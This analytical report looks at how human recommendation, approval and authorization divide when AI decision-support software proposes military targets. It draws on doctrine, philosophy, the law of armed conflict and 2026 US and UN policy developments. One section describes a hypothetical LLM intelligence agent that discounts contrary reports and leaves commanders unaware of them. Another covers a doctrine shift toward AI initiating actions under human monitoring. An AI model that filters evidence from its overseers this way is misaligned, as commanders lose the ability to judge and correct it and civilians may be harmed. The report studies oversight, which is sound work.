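# Recommendation, Approval and Authorization in Human-Machine Decisions to Use Force

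## How a suggested target becomes a strike

Military targeting is the process by which armed forces choose what to attack, match a weapon to it and check the result. Intelligence analysts, lawyers, planners and commanders all work on a target before it reaches an aircraft or gun crew. Computers have helped them for decades, for example by detecting aircraft or calculating how far one can fly. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) describes a newer generation of tools that learn patterns from large volumes of data and can suggest targets or whole courses of action. Armed forces that use such tools say that a human still decides.

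The word "decides" is too imprecise for this process because it doesn't distinguish between recommendation, approval and authorization. A recommendation is an output that proposes an action or a target. It gives a reason to act but not permission. An approval is a person's acceptance of a particular recommendation, at any stage of the process. An authorization is the act by which someone with the authority to do so permits the use of force and becomes answerable for it. One strike can involve many recommendations and several approvals before anyone authorizes force.

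### The warehouse

In an invented case, a multinational force is at war, and a warehouse stands on the edge of a town behind enemy lines. Software that combines satellite images, vehicle movements and intercepted radio traffic finds that the building resembles known ammunition stores. It shows an analyst the warehouse's coordinates, a label and a score of 0.87.

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) and the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018, with a newer edition since 2024) describe what would normally happen next. Both use a six-phase cycle that starts with the commander's guidance and ends with an assessment of the damage. In a NATO operation, the alliance's governing council approves broad sets of targets, and the force commander then sets objectives and guidance within them. The software's flag on the warehouse matters only because someone had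 already decided that ammunition stores were worth attacking.

At detection, the software recommends a target by showing the analyst a label, a score and perhaps images. Little has changed at this point, except that one building out of thousands now has the analyst's attention. The recommendation also leaves out the buildings that the software ranked low, so the analyst does not see them.

The first approval comes when the analyst accepts the flag and nominates the building for further work. This opens a target folder, which in the US system is a set of linked web pages holding the intelligence, planning and legal information on one target. The analyst has to fill in what the building is, where it stands, what it does for the enemy and why it matters. People later in the process may read a description such as "ammunition storage, supplies the northern brigade" without ever seeing the original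 score of 0.87.

The recommendation next goes to reviewers, meaning anyone who checks it before authorization. An imagery specialist on the intelligence staff looks for what NATO calls positive identification, which is "reasonable certainty" that the thing at this location, with this function, is a valid military objective. A new photograph or a report from someone who has been inside would be independent evidence, information about the target that comes from neither the recommending system nor the data it used. Re-examining the same satellite image could reveal that it was misread, but not that the image itself is misleading.

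US forces can also send the folder to outside intelligence agencies, a step called vetting. The Joint Chiefs of Staff make it optional and want it reserved for targets with a high risk of misidentification or of partly civilian use, because vetting every target would overwhelm the agencies. The agencies' answers are meant to make the uncertainty clear, "not to reduce or share in the risk of a strike". They do not bind the commander, so the process could lawfully continue even if an agency replied that the warehouse looked like a furniture depot.

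The folder then goes to a validation board of operations, intelligence and legal staff, chaired by the force commander or a delegate. The board asks whether the target fits the commander's objectives, whether its sources are credible, and whether attacking it would comply with the law and the force's own rules. The legal adviser checks the folder for signs of civilian use and can ask for more intelligence. If a local firm still keeps furniture on the ground floor, for example, the board might put the warehouse on the restricted list with a condition such as "only at night". With or without a restriction, the warehouse is now a valid target, but nobody may attack it yet. NATO separates the list of validated targets from the list of targets the commander has ordered the force to engage.

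Planners then pair the target with a weapon, and a certified analyst estimates the civilian harm. The analyst starts with the building's position and its distance from houses, then varies the type of weapon, the method of attack and the hour. A large bomb at noon might reach the row of houses across the road, while a smaller one at three in the morning would mostly spare them. NATO has no estimation method of its own and uses the American one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff insist that no one should decide on a strike "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process", and they send cases above a set level of expected harm to the Secretary of Defense or the President. The estimate relies on the folder's description of the building, and changing the weapon cannot correct an error in that description. If the warehouse is really a furniture depot with a night shift, a strike timed for three in the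 morning to reduce civilian harm would hit it while the workers are inside.

### Where the authorization falls

Staff gather the validated targets into a prioritized draft list, which the commander can accept, reject or change. In the US procedure, staff condense each target's folder into a brief that covers the target, the weapon options, the expected civilian harm and the chance that the weapon gets through. The commander does not normally read the folders. Once the commander signs, the list becomes what NATO calls "a formal order to component commands to engage targets". This order is the authorization to use force against the warehouse, and the commander answers for it.

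In practice, the commander signs a list on which the warehouse may be one entry among many. The list may hold more targets than the force can attack, so being on it does not guarantee a strike. NATO provides for a separate briefing on a particular target if required, especially when planners cannot reduce the expected civilian harm. A target that appears to raise no concerns is therefore the least likely to get the commander's individual attention, and a confidently misidentified target can appear that way.

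Official documents often use "approve" and "authorize" interchangeably. NATO defines "target engagement authority" as the authority granted to a commander "to approve target engagement", and uses "authorise" for the same act in an annex on urgent targets. The Joint Chiefs of Staff write of the decision "to authorize a strike" and, a few pages later, of "target engagement approved". This report uses "approve" for what the analyst, the imagery specialist, the lawyer and the board do, and "authorize" for the decision of the commander who holds the authority.

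The air component then issues its orders, and a crew plans the mission. The crew has an aimpoint and may have live video. It cannot expand the commander's authorization, but it can withhold the weapon. NATO says an attack should stop if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The crew is the last group able to notice signs of civilian use, such as furniture vans queuing at the loading dock. Releasing the weapon carries out the authorization and cannot be undone.

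After the strike, analysts compare before-and-after images, judge whether the building still functions, look at the harm around it, and recommend another strike or the target's removal from the list. Either recommendation starts the cycle again. A string of secondary explosions would be good evidence that the software was right about the ammunition. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff list four products of the assessment phase (damage to the target, performance of the weapon, collateral damage, and advice on a further attack), and none of them covers whether the original identification was correct. NATO's list of outputs has the same gap. A force that followed only these lists could strike many flagged buildings without learning how often the flags were wrong.

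### Less time, and authority further down

For targets that will not stay in place, such as a missile launcher on the back of a lorry, both manuals provide a faster procedure called dynamic targeting. Its steps are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess (NATO adds "exploit" before the last). The work is similar, but much of it happens at the same time. The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that an aircraft with both sensors and weapons may take a target from detection to attack by itself, with "a much abbreviated coordination and approval process".

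This speed depends on decisions commanders make in advance. Some of these decisions are in the rules of engagement, the orders that state when, against what and on whose authority force may be used. Such rules might allow attacks on ammunition stores throughout a district, forbid them close to a hospital, and reserve to a general any strike likely to kill civilians. The rules may be stricter than the law, but NATO states that its targeting guidance may never be looser.

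A commander who holds target engagement authority may also delegate it if the operation plan permits, taking account of the type of target, the risk, the weapon and the expected civilian harm. For urgent targets, NATO wants the authority held at "the lowest practical level", so an officer in an air operations centre, rather than the general, may authorize the strike on the lorry. Even after a NATO commander authorizes a strike, the government that owns the aircraft can refuse to take part.

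Delegation moves the right to permit force from one person to another. No part of that right passes to the software, no matter how early in the process the software is used or how good its record is.

### Software that advises and weapons that select

The software in the warehouse case is a decision-support system, which analyses information and offers people assessments or recommendations but does not release weapons itself. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, identify actual or near-term uses in compiling target lists, tracking, choosing munitions and assessing damage, so a single strike could draw on machine advice at nearly every step above. Nadibaidze and colleagues are wary of the word "support" because it presumes that the software strengthens the human role, when in many cases the software appears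 to weaken it.

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Suppose the force had sent a drone to circle the district for six hours and attack any building that matched a stored profile of an ammunition depot. No one would have approved the warehouse as a target, because no one would have known about it before the drone attacked. A commander would still have authorized force in general terms, against a type of object in a set area for a set time. Blanchard and Bruun describe the difference in risk similarly. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian object for a military one attacks it unless something prevents the attack, but when a decision-support system makes the same mistake, a person has to believe it and act on it before anyone is hurt.

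The same machine can be a decision-support system in one mode and not in another. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to fire at a target the system has selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which it fires by itself. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that a system's settings and orders can determine which category it belongs to. Classifying a system as decision support establishes that a person stands between its output and the weapon, but not what that person contributes.

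### What the person contributes

People can rely on machine advice too much or too little. Automation bias is relying on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants, and it produces two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice, as when the imagery specialist passes a furniture depot as an ammunition store because the software labelled it one. An omission error is failing to act because the automation gave no alert, as when nobody checks for a new clinic next door because the software raised no warning. Algorithm aversion is rejecting automated advice that is correct or better than one's own judgment. A specialist who was misled by one bad flag last month might reject ten good ones.

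The quality of this review is hard to judge from outside, because the agreement rate, the share of recommendations that people approve, can be the same whether the review is careful or random. Suppose 5 of every 100 flags are wrong and the specialist approves 95 percent of them. The specialist may be rejecting exactly the five wrong flags, or may be rejecting five at random, which would catch on average only about one of the 20 wrong flags in every 400.

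The same doubt applies to the commander. Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is the power to determine what is decided. The general has formal authority over the warehouse throughout. But if the analyst accepted the score, the specialist and the lawyer trusted the analyst's sentence, and the general signed because they had all said yes, then whoever set the software's threshold had more real authority over that building than the general did. The four approvals and the authorization on file could reflect five judgments or none. Reviewers and commanders therefore need to find out when an approval adds a judgment and when it only passes on a recommendation.

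## Why recommending, approving and authorizing count as different acts

Long before targeting software existed, philosophers found reasons not to treat a sequence like this as one decision made in stages, even if the analyst, the lawyer and the general each accepted the warehouse because the person before them had. They found most of these reasons while thinking about kings, promises and parents.

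### Advice, command and permission

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes pointed out that the words "do this" can be either advice or an order, and that people confuse the two when it suits their argument. He told them apart by the reason the speaker offers. A person who commands speaks "without expecting other reason than the will of him that says it", while a counsellor argues from the listener's own benefit. Hobbes held that someone who has promised to obey must carry out a command. People are free to ignore counsel because they hurt only themselves by doing so, but if they promise to follow it, it takes on the nature of a command.

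A general may well have a duty to heed advice about a target. If the general ignores a warning that the warehouse is a furniture depot, the furniture workers get hurt. Hobbes's reason for denying such a duty, that people who ignore advice harm only themselves, therefore fails here. Owens's *What Is the Problem with Authority?* gives a better account. A patient may have a duty to follow a doctor's advice, perhaps because the patient owes it to a family to stay healthy, but the doctor did not create that duty by announcing it. An officer who gives a binding order does create a duty by announcing it.

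Philosophers call this ability a normative power. *Normative powers* (Pruss 2022) defines it as "a power to change a normative condition", roughly what people must, may or may not do. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who developed the idea, said such a change comes about "normatively" and not "causally". A report of furniture vans at the loading dock gives the general a reason to hold back, no matter who sent it. When the general signs the target list, the building doesn't change, but air crews are now permitted to attack it.

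An order also changes who answers for the result. Owens imagines a soldier whose officer tells him to confiscate a car. On Raz's account, the soldier should leave it to the officer to weigh most of the reasons against taking it, such as the inconvenience to the motorist. Owens thinks this misses something. The soldier can send anyone who complains to the officer, and if the army turns out not to need the car, the fault is the officer's. Someone who merely asks a friend for help may share the blame for what the friend does, but doesn't take it over. (Armed forces don't let responsibility move up this completely, since a crew must still withhold the weapon from a civilian building.)

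In *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), the philosopher J. L. Austin discussed utterances that perform an act instead of describing one, such as "I name this ship". He distinguished a verdict, such as assessing damages, which evidence can support or undermine, from a decision that something is to be so, such as awarding damages. The imagery specialist's identification of the warehouse is a verdict, because the building either holds ammunition or it doesn't. The general's signature is a decision, because it may be foolish or unlawful but can't be false.

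Austin himself grouped recommending, ordering, approving and authorizing together as exercises of power or influence, but he added that authorizing, like permitting and consenting, commits the speaker to a course of action. He also observed that approving can be either an exercise of authority or a reaction to what someone else has done, and this ambiguity causes trouble in targeting manuals.

A good record is a reason to trust software, but it doesn't seem to give the software standing to demand anything. Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. As Darwall (2011) summarizes the answer in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, the usual justification is that people would comply better with the reasons they already have if they treated the other's directives as binding. By that standard, software that found ammunition stores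 more reliably than any general might seem to have authority. Darwall objects that this is the wrong kind of reason for authority, and the objection seems right here. Placani (2021) stresses another condition in Raz's account, that people must be able to recognize a legitimate authority. A general who has never learned how often the software's flags were right could not recognize it as one.

### Four cases at the warehouse

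Suppose the software is right about the ammunition, and a pilot on another mission sees the flag on a shared map and bombs the building before anyone has authorized it. The pilot had a good reason and hit a military target, but the correct recommendation only clears the pilot of misidentifying the building. The general might have had reasons to wait that no image could show, such as agents following lorries from the warehouse to find the enemy's forward depots. Nobody above the pilot has taken responsibility for the strike, so the pilot cannot refer complaints upward.

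In the opposite case, an intelligence agency replies that the building looks like a furniture depot, the software's score falls to 0.3, and the general authorizes the strike anyway. The authorization takes effect because advice does not bind the commander, but authorization cannot make an unlawful attack lawful. Having received the advice, however, the general can no longer plead ignorance afterwards. If the force's rules had required the agency's consent, the agency would have held a veto and therefore a share of the authority, even if everyone still called its reply advice.

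Commanders also permit force in advance, as with the drone sent to circle the district. Suppose the general gives air crews a similar order covering all ammunition stores there for the next six hours. The analyst's approval of the warehouse would normally only open a folder, but now it brings the building under the order, and a strike can follow directly.

The wording of such an order determines which targets it permits. If it covers "ammunition stores", a crew that bombs a furniture depot has struck something the general never permitted. If it covers "buildings that the software scores above 0.8", a crew that bombs a depot scored at 0.87 has done what the general ordered. With the second wording, the general has promised in advance to follow counsel, as in Hobbes's exception, and the software's output works like a command although nobody gave the software authority. The general is responsible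 for choosing that rule.

In *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, a 2026 essay on the law of targeting, Villar doubts that judgment in advance can be enough where the law requires judgment case by case. Civilians who take a direct part in the fighting lose legal protection only while they are doing so, and a commander cannot know the day before who will be taking part at a given time. The objection is strong when the target is a person but much weaker when it is a warship, because it will still be a warship the next day.

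In the last case, an analyst with no power to permit strikes clicks "approve", and the air crew takes it for the general's order because its screen shows the same word for every stage. Austin would call the analyst's click a misfire. It authorizes nothing, just as a wedding conducted by the purser marries nobody if only the captain may conduct it. But the crew can still act on the click and destroy a building. Crews can also fire with no order at all, as when an Iranian air-defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in 2020 without the permission its procedures required.

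### Reasons for keeping the acts apart

People harmed by a strike can demand an explanation from whoever authorized it, but not from a software-generated score. Hobbes held that a ruler who asks for counsel is its author and so cannot fairly punish the counsellor for giving it. By the same reasoning, a commander who asks software for targets is responsible for the targets it recommends. If recommendation and authorization merge, the commander can blame the software, the developer can blame the commander for signing off, and each will be partly right.

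Some of the questions also can't be settled by data alone. A photograph can help to show whether a warehouse holds ammunition, but not whether destroying the ammunition is worth a one-in-ten chance of killing the family across the road. Someone has to weigh the military gain against the risk to their lives, and better sensors would only make the estimates of both more precise. A force that sets a numerical limit on civilian deaths and lets software apply it has still made this judgment, but it has done so earlier and with less knowledge of the people at risk.

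Separating the acts gives people more chances to catch errors, provided they don't all rely on the same source. Suppose two reviewers each catch four wrong flags out of five. If their misses are unrelated, one wrong flag in 25 gets past both. If they miss the same flags because both rely on the analyst's description, one in five gets past both. Hobbes gave a similar reason for advising rulers to hear their counsellors one at a time. In an assembly, he argued, people say "aye" because someone else spoke well or because they fear displeasing somebody.

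The separation also keeps force under political control. A government limits its army through a chain of command, in which each person's authority comes from the person above. An engineer outside that chain might double the number of buildings on the list by lowering the software's threshold from 0.9 to 0.8. As long as the list is only a recommendation, commanders who answer to the government can reject the extra buildings.

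### An authorization with nothing in it

All of this assumes that the authorizer has something to judge. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, argues that this may stop being true once armed forces use agents built on large language models to combine intelligence. Such an agent can direct sensors, choose which reports to trust, break a broad instruction into smaller tasks and build on its earlier conclusions, all without asking anyone. Davidovic compares it to a police officer who gives a prosecutor the evidence of guilt but leaves out the video that supports the alibi. The prosecutor brings charges in good faith, but the officer has determined the outcome. At the warehouse, an agent might discount a report of furniture vans as unreliable and never point a camera at the loading dock. The general would then see a folder with no contrary evidence, and Davidovic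 asks what the general would be authorizing in such a case.

Villar worries that the human operators of existing decision-support systems may contribute no more than "nominal input". *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes a gradual version of this problem, in which people keep the authority to decide while the system ranks and narrows their options. Economists model the same situation as a split between formal and real authority.

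One reply is that commanders have always worked this way, since a general normally sees only what staff officers put in the brief. If selection by others made an authorization meaningless, few generals in history would have authorized anything. This is a good answer to the claim that selection alone is the problem. Software also has an advantage over human advisers in that it has no career ambitions. Hobbes thought counsellors were always suspect because they had ambitions of their own.

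The reply is weaker on how the advice can be checked. A general can ask a staff officer what the brief leaves out and interrupt when the answer is vague, and an officer who hid the furniture vans would risk their career. Software that shows only a score can't be questioned. A language-model agent can answer questions, but its answers come from the same system the general is trying to check. Davidovic makes a similar point about using a second AI system to supervise the first, since the second would need checking too. Staff officers also make different mistakes from one another, whereas a single system that feeds the analyst, the lawyer and the general can mislead all three in the same way, and repeat the error at many other buildings.

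The other reply is that people can accept responsibility for things they haven't personally verified. Owens's officer answers for the confiscated car without having seen it. Austin goes further and holds that a person who says "I promise" without intending to keep the promise has still promised. He distrusts the idea that the real promise is an inner act behind the words, because it gives an excuse to anyone who promises insincerely. On this view, a general who signs without thinking has authorized the strike and cannot later dismiss the signature as a formality.

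Authorizing a strike settles who answers for it afterwards, but it doesn't supply the judgment needed beforehand. The law of armed conflict requires those who decide on an attack to do what is feasible to verify the target. A general can still sensibly accept a risk without checking each building if tests in similar terrain have shown that, say, five in every hundred buildings flagged as targets are flagged wrongly and reviewers catch four of those five. The general has then judged a process and its error rate, and the order authorizes in advance whatever targets the process passes, even if it takes the form of a list of addresses. Davidovic doubts that testing can support even this kind of judgment for language-model agents, because they adapt as they work and may behave differently in the field than in the test. This doubt applies less to an older image classifier, which at least gives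 the same score to the same picture.

### Restraint

Fast machine advice may also change the people who receive it. Nadibaidze, in *Do AI Decision Support Systems 'Support' Humans in Military Decision-Making*, points to accounts of Israeli personnel who appeared to "rubber stamp" targets within seconds, and quotes the political scientist Charli Carpenter's concern about making "human decision-making too robotic". Hesitation takes time and some knowledge of the people involved. An officer with 20 seconds to consider a house sees an address, without the knowledge of the children there that a day of watching would have given. Annett and Giordano add that commanders may come to judge operations by what they can measure, and may see the effects of a strike only through the same data systems that informed it.

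The opposing argument begins with the fact that people judge badly when they are tired, frightened or angry. If soldiers have a duty to spare civilians, then advice that helps them do so serves a reason they already have, which is the kind of benefit Raz had in mind. Software could warn the general at two in the morning that a night shift is working in the warehouse, and a recommendation can be to hold fire as well as to strike. Villar accepts that a tool that only presents the information it has gathered leaves people free to make the legal assessment themselves, but objects to systems that supply ready-made targets.

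Both sides could be right about the same software, depending on how an army uses it. A force that uses it to process ten times as many targets with the same reviewers leaves them a tenth of the time for each one. A force that keeps the number of targets steady could spend the time it saves on looking for the furniture vans.

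## What law and military rules say about who decides

The law of armed conflict sets a minimum for how carefully an army must check a target. The main rules are in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. More than 170 states have joined the treaty. The United States, Israel, Iran and Turkey have not, but lawyers widely regard the core of Article 57 as customary law, which binds every state.

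Article 57 places its main duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", whatever their rank. Switzerland found this phrase too broad. When it joined the treaty in 1982, it accepted the duties only for commanders of battalions and larger units, a condition it dropped in 2005. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the Conventions, published a commentary on the treaty in 1987. According to the commentary, some negotiators worried about the burden on junior officers, but a large majority wanted one rule for every situation, including close combat, where a junior officer may have to decide.

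### Whether a reviewer decides

At the warehouse, the general who signs the target list decides upon the attack, and the staff who choose the bomb and the time plan it. The legal adviser probably does neither, since Article 82 of the same treaty gives legal advisers the job of advising commanders. The imagery specialist's role is harder to classify. If the board and the general still have to act after the specialist confirms that the building is an ammunition store, the specialist seems only to supply facts for their decision. But if the general has already issued the standing order described earlier, which permits attacks on every ammunition store in the district for six hours, the specialist's confirmation might be the last human judgment about the building before a crew sets out. In that case, it is hard to see who else decided on that particular attack.

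On the most natural reading of Article 57, a reviewer "decides" on a target, whatever their job title, when nobody later in the process has a real choice about it. This doesn't release the general from the article's duties, because it can bind several people at once. International courts have not yet ruled on this in a case about targets that software proposed.

The people who configure software can be among "those who" plan or decide on attacks, though the software itself can't. A staff officer who lowers a classifier's threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 for next week's operation is plausibly planning attacks, while an engineer who trained the classifier three years ago, with no particular attack in view, plausibly isn't.

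### Verifying the target and weighing the harm

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. When Britain ratified the treaty, it took "feasible" to mean practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. The ICRC's commentary accepts that commanders can't know every target personally and must rely on what others tell them, but it holds that even a slight doubt obliges them to call for more information.

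The warehouse's score of 0.87 leaves more than a slight doubt. If the scores are accurate, 13 of every 100 buildings with that score are something else. Article 57 contains no numerical threshold, so the score cannot show by itself whether the general has done enough. That depends on what else the force could have done. The warehouse isn't going anywhere, and if a drone is free that afternoon, sending it over the loading dock is feasible. For a missile launcher that is about to fire, a few seconds of checking may be all that is possible. A force that leaves its reviewers 20 seconds per target because it chose to process more targets has a weak claim that further checking wasn't feasible. (Article 57 sets no minimum time, though some people have proposed one.)

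The same people must not launch an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that would be "excessive" in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage" they anticipate. In the 2003 *Galić* case, judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. A general whose folder lacked the report of furniture vans could pass that test if nothing hinted at the omission, but one who knew that the software discarded low-confidence reports and never asked to see them would be in a much weaker position.

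Article 57 also requires that an attack stop if the target turns out not to be military, but it does not specify who must stop it. That duty can therefore apply to the crew, even though they did not help choose the building.

### When the recommendation was wrong

In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had proposed the target, believing it was a Yugoslav arms agency. The databases that officials used to check the proposal still listed the embassy at its old address, so several checks missed the error.

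A committee advising the tribunal's prosecutor reviewed the campaign in 2000. It thought the aircrew should bear no responsibility for having received the wrong target, and that it would be inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible for wrong information from another agency. It added that precautions that work in a very high percentage of cases aren't necessarily inadequate because they fail in a few. This was advice to a prosecutor, not a judgment, but the reasoning carries over easily to software, since a commander could point to a low error rate. However, the committee also expected commanders to set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence, and a commander who had never measured the error rate would have trouble showing that such a system existed.

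Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a superior answers for the crimes of subordinates if the superior knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine is of limited help here because it applies only when a subordinate has committed a crime. Software can't commit one. An analyst who honestly mistakes a furniture depot for an ammunition store doesn't commit one either, because the relevant war crimes require intent or, on the *Galić* judges' reading, at least recklessness. A general who learns that reviewers are approving everything, and that civilians are dying as a result, may come closer to recklessness. In the ordinary case of an honest error, the remaining sources of accountability are the commander's own duty under Article 57, military discipline, and the state's liability for what its forces do.

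### The American directive on autonomous weapons

American forces also work under the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a directive first issued in 2012. It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to make sure that the people in charge can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to decisions about force. Because this is a design requirement, a weapon can meet it by allowing people to use their judgment, even if they use little of it in a particular case.

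The directive allows weapons to select and engage targets without a person choosing each one, provided that three senior officials clear the type of weapon before development and again before it enters service. Some types need no such clearance, including supervised systems that protect bases and ships against incoming missiles, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive it when the military need is urgent. The directive uses "approve" for this clearance, which is different from accepting a recommendation or permitting a strike.

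Those who "authorize the use of, direct the use of, or operate" the weapons must act with appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. In the warehouse case, this covers the general, the crew, and an officer who directs the mission. It doesn't cover the analyst or the imagery specialist unless "direct" is read very broadly.

The directive doesn't cover the software on the analyst's screen, because it excludes unarmed platforms and "systems that are not weapon systems". But its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions such as cueing potential targets to operators and prioritizing them, so it would cover the warehouse software if engineers built it into a missile launcher's console. The department would then have to test the software realistically, make its interface readable and let the relevant staff audit its data sources. None of those provisions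 applies when the same software runs in an intelligence office. The law of war still applies there, as do the targeting doctrine and the department's general AI principles, under which personnel remain responsible for the AI they use.

Even an extended directive might fit the problem badly. Much of its testing regime is meant to prevent "unintended engagements", meaning force against people or objects that commanders or operators "did not intend to be the targets". This definition clearly covers a weapon that strays off course, but it less obviously covers a bomb that hits the furniture depot it was aimed at, because the general intended to strike that building and was wrong only about what it was.

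### The American changes of 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine, replacing the 2018 manual that sets out the six-phase cycle. It has not released the new text, but Bloomberg News reviewed it, and The Straits Times published Bloomberg's account in *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*. A new chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which "a human initiates actions" to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The new text also raises the possibility that the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

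With human monitoring, a recommendation would take effect unless somebody stopped it. The person would veto force rather than permit it, so an inattentive monitor would let the action go ahead. The only authorization would be whatever the commander had permitted in advance. These passages are a forecast and do not permit anyone to operate this way now. Elsewhere the doctrine warns against over-reliance on AI output "without human oversight" and keeps commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks. It also expects AI to corroborate target data by comparing several platforms, which would supply independent evidence only if the comparison drew on fresh data.

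In June, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. The update must ensure the adoption of AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", and it must fit a policy of adopting AI faster. The memorandum defines the chain of command as a "succession of individuals", so software can't be part of it. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which a veto would satisfy. Its paragraph on accountability covers free speech, surveillance and privacy, but not targeting. Its only reference to human oversight is a complaint that competitors neglect it.

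The deadline passed in early September, and no new directive had appeared by the end of that month, according to RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*, a Russian-language summary of Washington Post reporting. None seems to have appeared since, so the 2023 text remains in force.

Senators have also put provisions on military AI into this year's defence bill, as Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the provisions would forbid the military to let AI decide on the use of a nuclear weapon, or to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment". Including planning would extend that standard to decision-support systems, which the directive leaves out, but the senators did not define the standard. The bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS described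 it in the summer, and its provisions bind nobody until both houses and the president accept them.

Officials have gone further in statements to the press than the department has in its written rules. One told NOTUS that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive contains no such requirement and sets out how the department may field weapons that work without a human in the loop. Another official, in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, promised a human in the loop "for critical operational decisions" without explaining which decisions are critical. Both statements may describe current practice accurately, but an officer who departed from them would break no published rule.

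### Agreements between states

The broadest international text is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. More than 50 states have endorsed it, though not China or Russia. It covers military AI in general, including decision-support systems, and is unusual in mentioning automation bias. Endorsing states agree to train the people who use these systems, or approve their use, to understand the systems' limits and to reduce that bias. The declaration is not legally binding.

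In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The wording covers the final decision but not the advice that leads to it. The United States had made a broader commitment in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, promising to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision. That would also cover a warning system that reports incoming missiles.

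There is much less in writing about other military decisions. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that month that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement.

The longest negotiation has taken place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty through which states ban or restrict particular weapons. On 4 September 2026 its expert group on lethal autonomous weapons adopted a report by consensus. The report's definition, which the legal scholar Aurel Sari discusses in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), covers a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target with loss of life,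 "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

A decision-support system whose output goes to a person would seem to fall outside this definition, but Sari finds the boundary unclear. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft, required the components to be "functionally integrated". The final wording requires only that they be "operating together". In a network of sensors, analysis software and weapons, the software might therefore count as part of the weapon system, and states might have to review its legality as they would a new weapon's. The group's chair maintained that the new wording means the same as the old. Either way, the exception depends on a human "intervention", and the definition sets no minimum for what the person must do.

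On the last day, the chair came closer to the question of who decides. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair said a "specific group of targets" in the definition means one that the attacking personnel "have themselves determined", such as a formation they have identified. If the system picks objects from within a general class, it counts as autonomous. The chair's example doesn't cover a list of 40 buildings that software compiled and an officer accepted in a minute. Whether the officer "determined" those targets raises the same problem as whether a reviewer "decides" under Article 57.

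The negotiators came close to stating directly who decides. UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, which relies partly on The Washington Post, reports that American and Russian diplomats got a requirement removed that a person verify an AI-selected target before a strike. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists other deletions, including all references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) had called the draft's testing and reliability requirements essential to meaningful human control.

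The final report affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgment. Turkey accepted it on the understanding that those words create no new legal standard. The Turkish delegate also read it as allowing autonomous functions within limits that a person authorized beforehand.

The American objection to stronger wording has some force. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) explains that US delegates rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". They argued that no single threshold can suit both a ship's defence against drones and a munition circling over a city, and that responsibility matters more than technical control. But good faith describes a person's sincerity, so a specialist who sincerely trusts the software can act in good faith without ever opening the photograph.

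In November the Convention's Review Conference gave the experts two more years. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the states agreed to "develop" an instrument. The mandate leaves the instrument's legal status open, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). According to Human Rights Watch, 70 parties to the Convention, a majority, had supported negotiations, but the Convention works by consensus. The talks concern weapons that select targets themselves. Jean-Marc Rickli, a security analyst quoted in Arab News' *'A moral red line'?*, called the agenda "very narrow" because it omits much of the AI already in use on the battlefield, particularly for generating targets.

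### Whether a human signature makes the software harmless

One defence of this gap is that decision-support systems need no special rules because a person still authorizes the strike. Article 57 already requires that person to verify a target suggested by software, just as they would verify one suggested by a satellite analyst. Because the article requires doing everything feasible to verify targets, it may even oblige a force to use software that is good at identifying clinics and schools.

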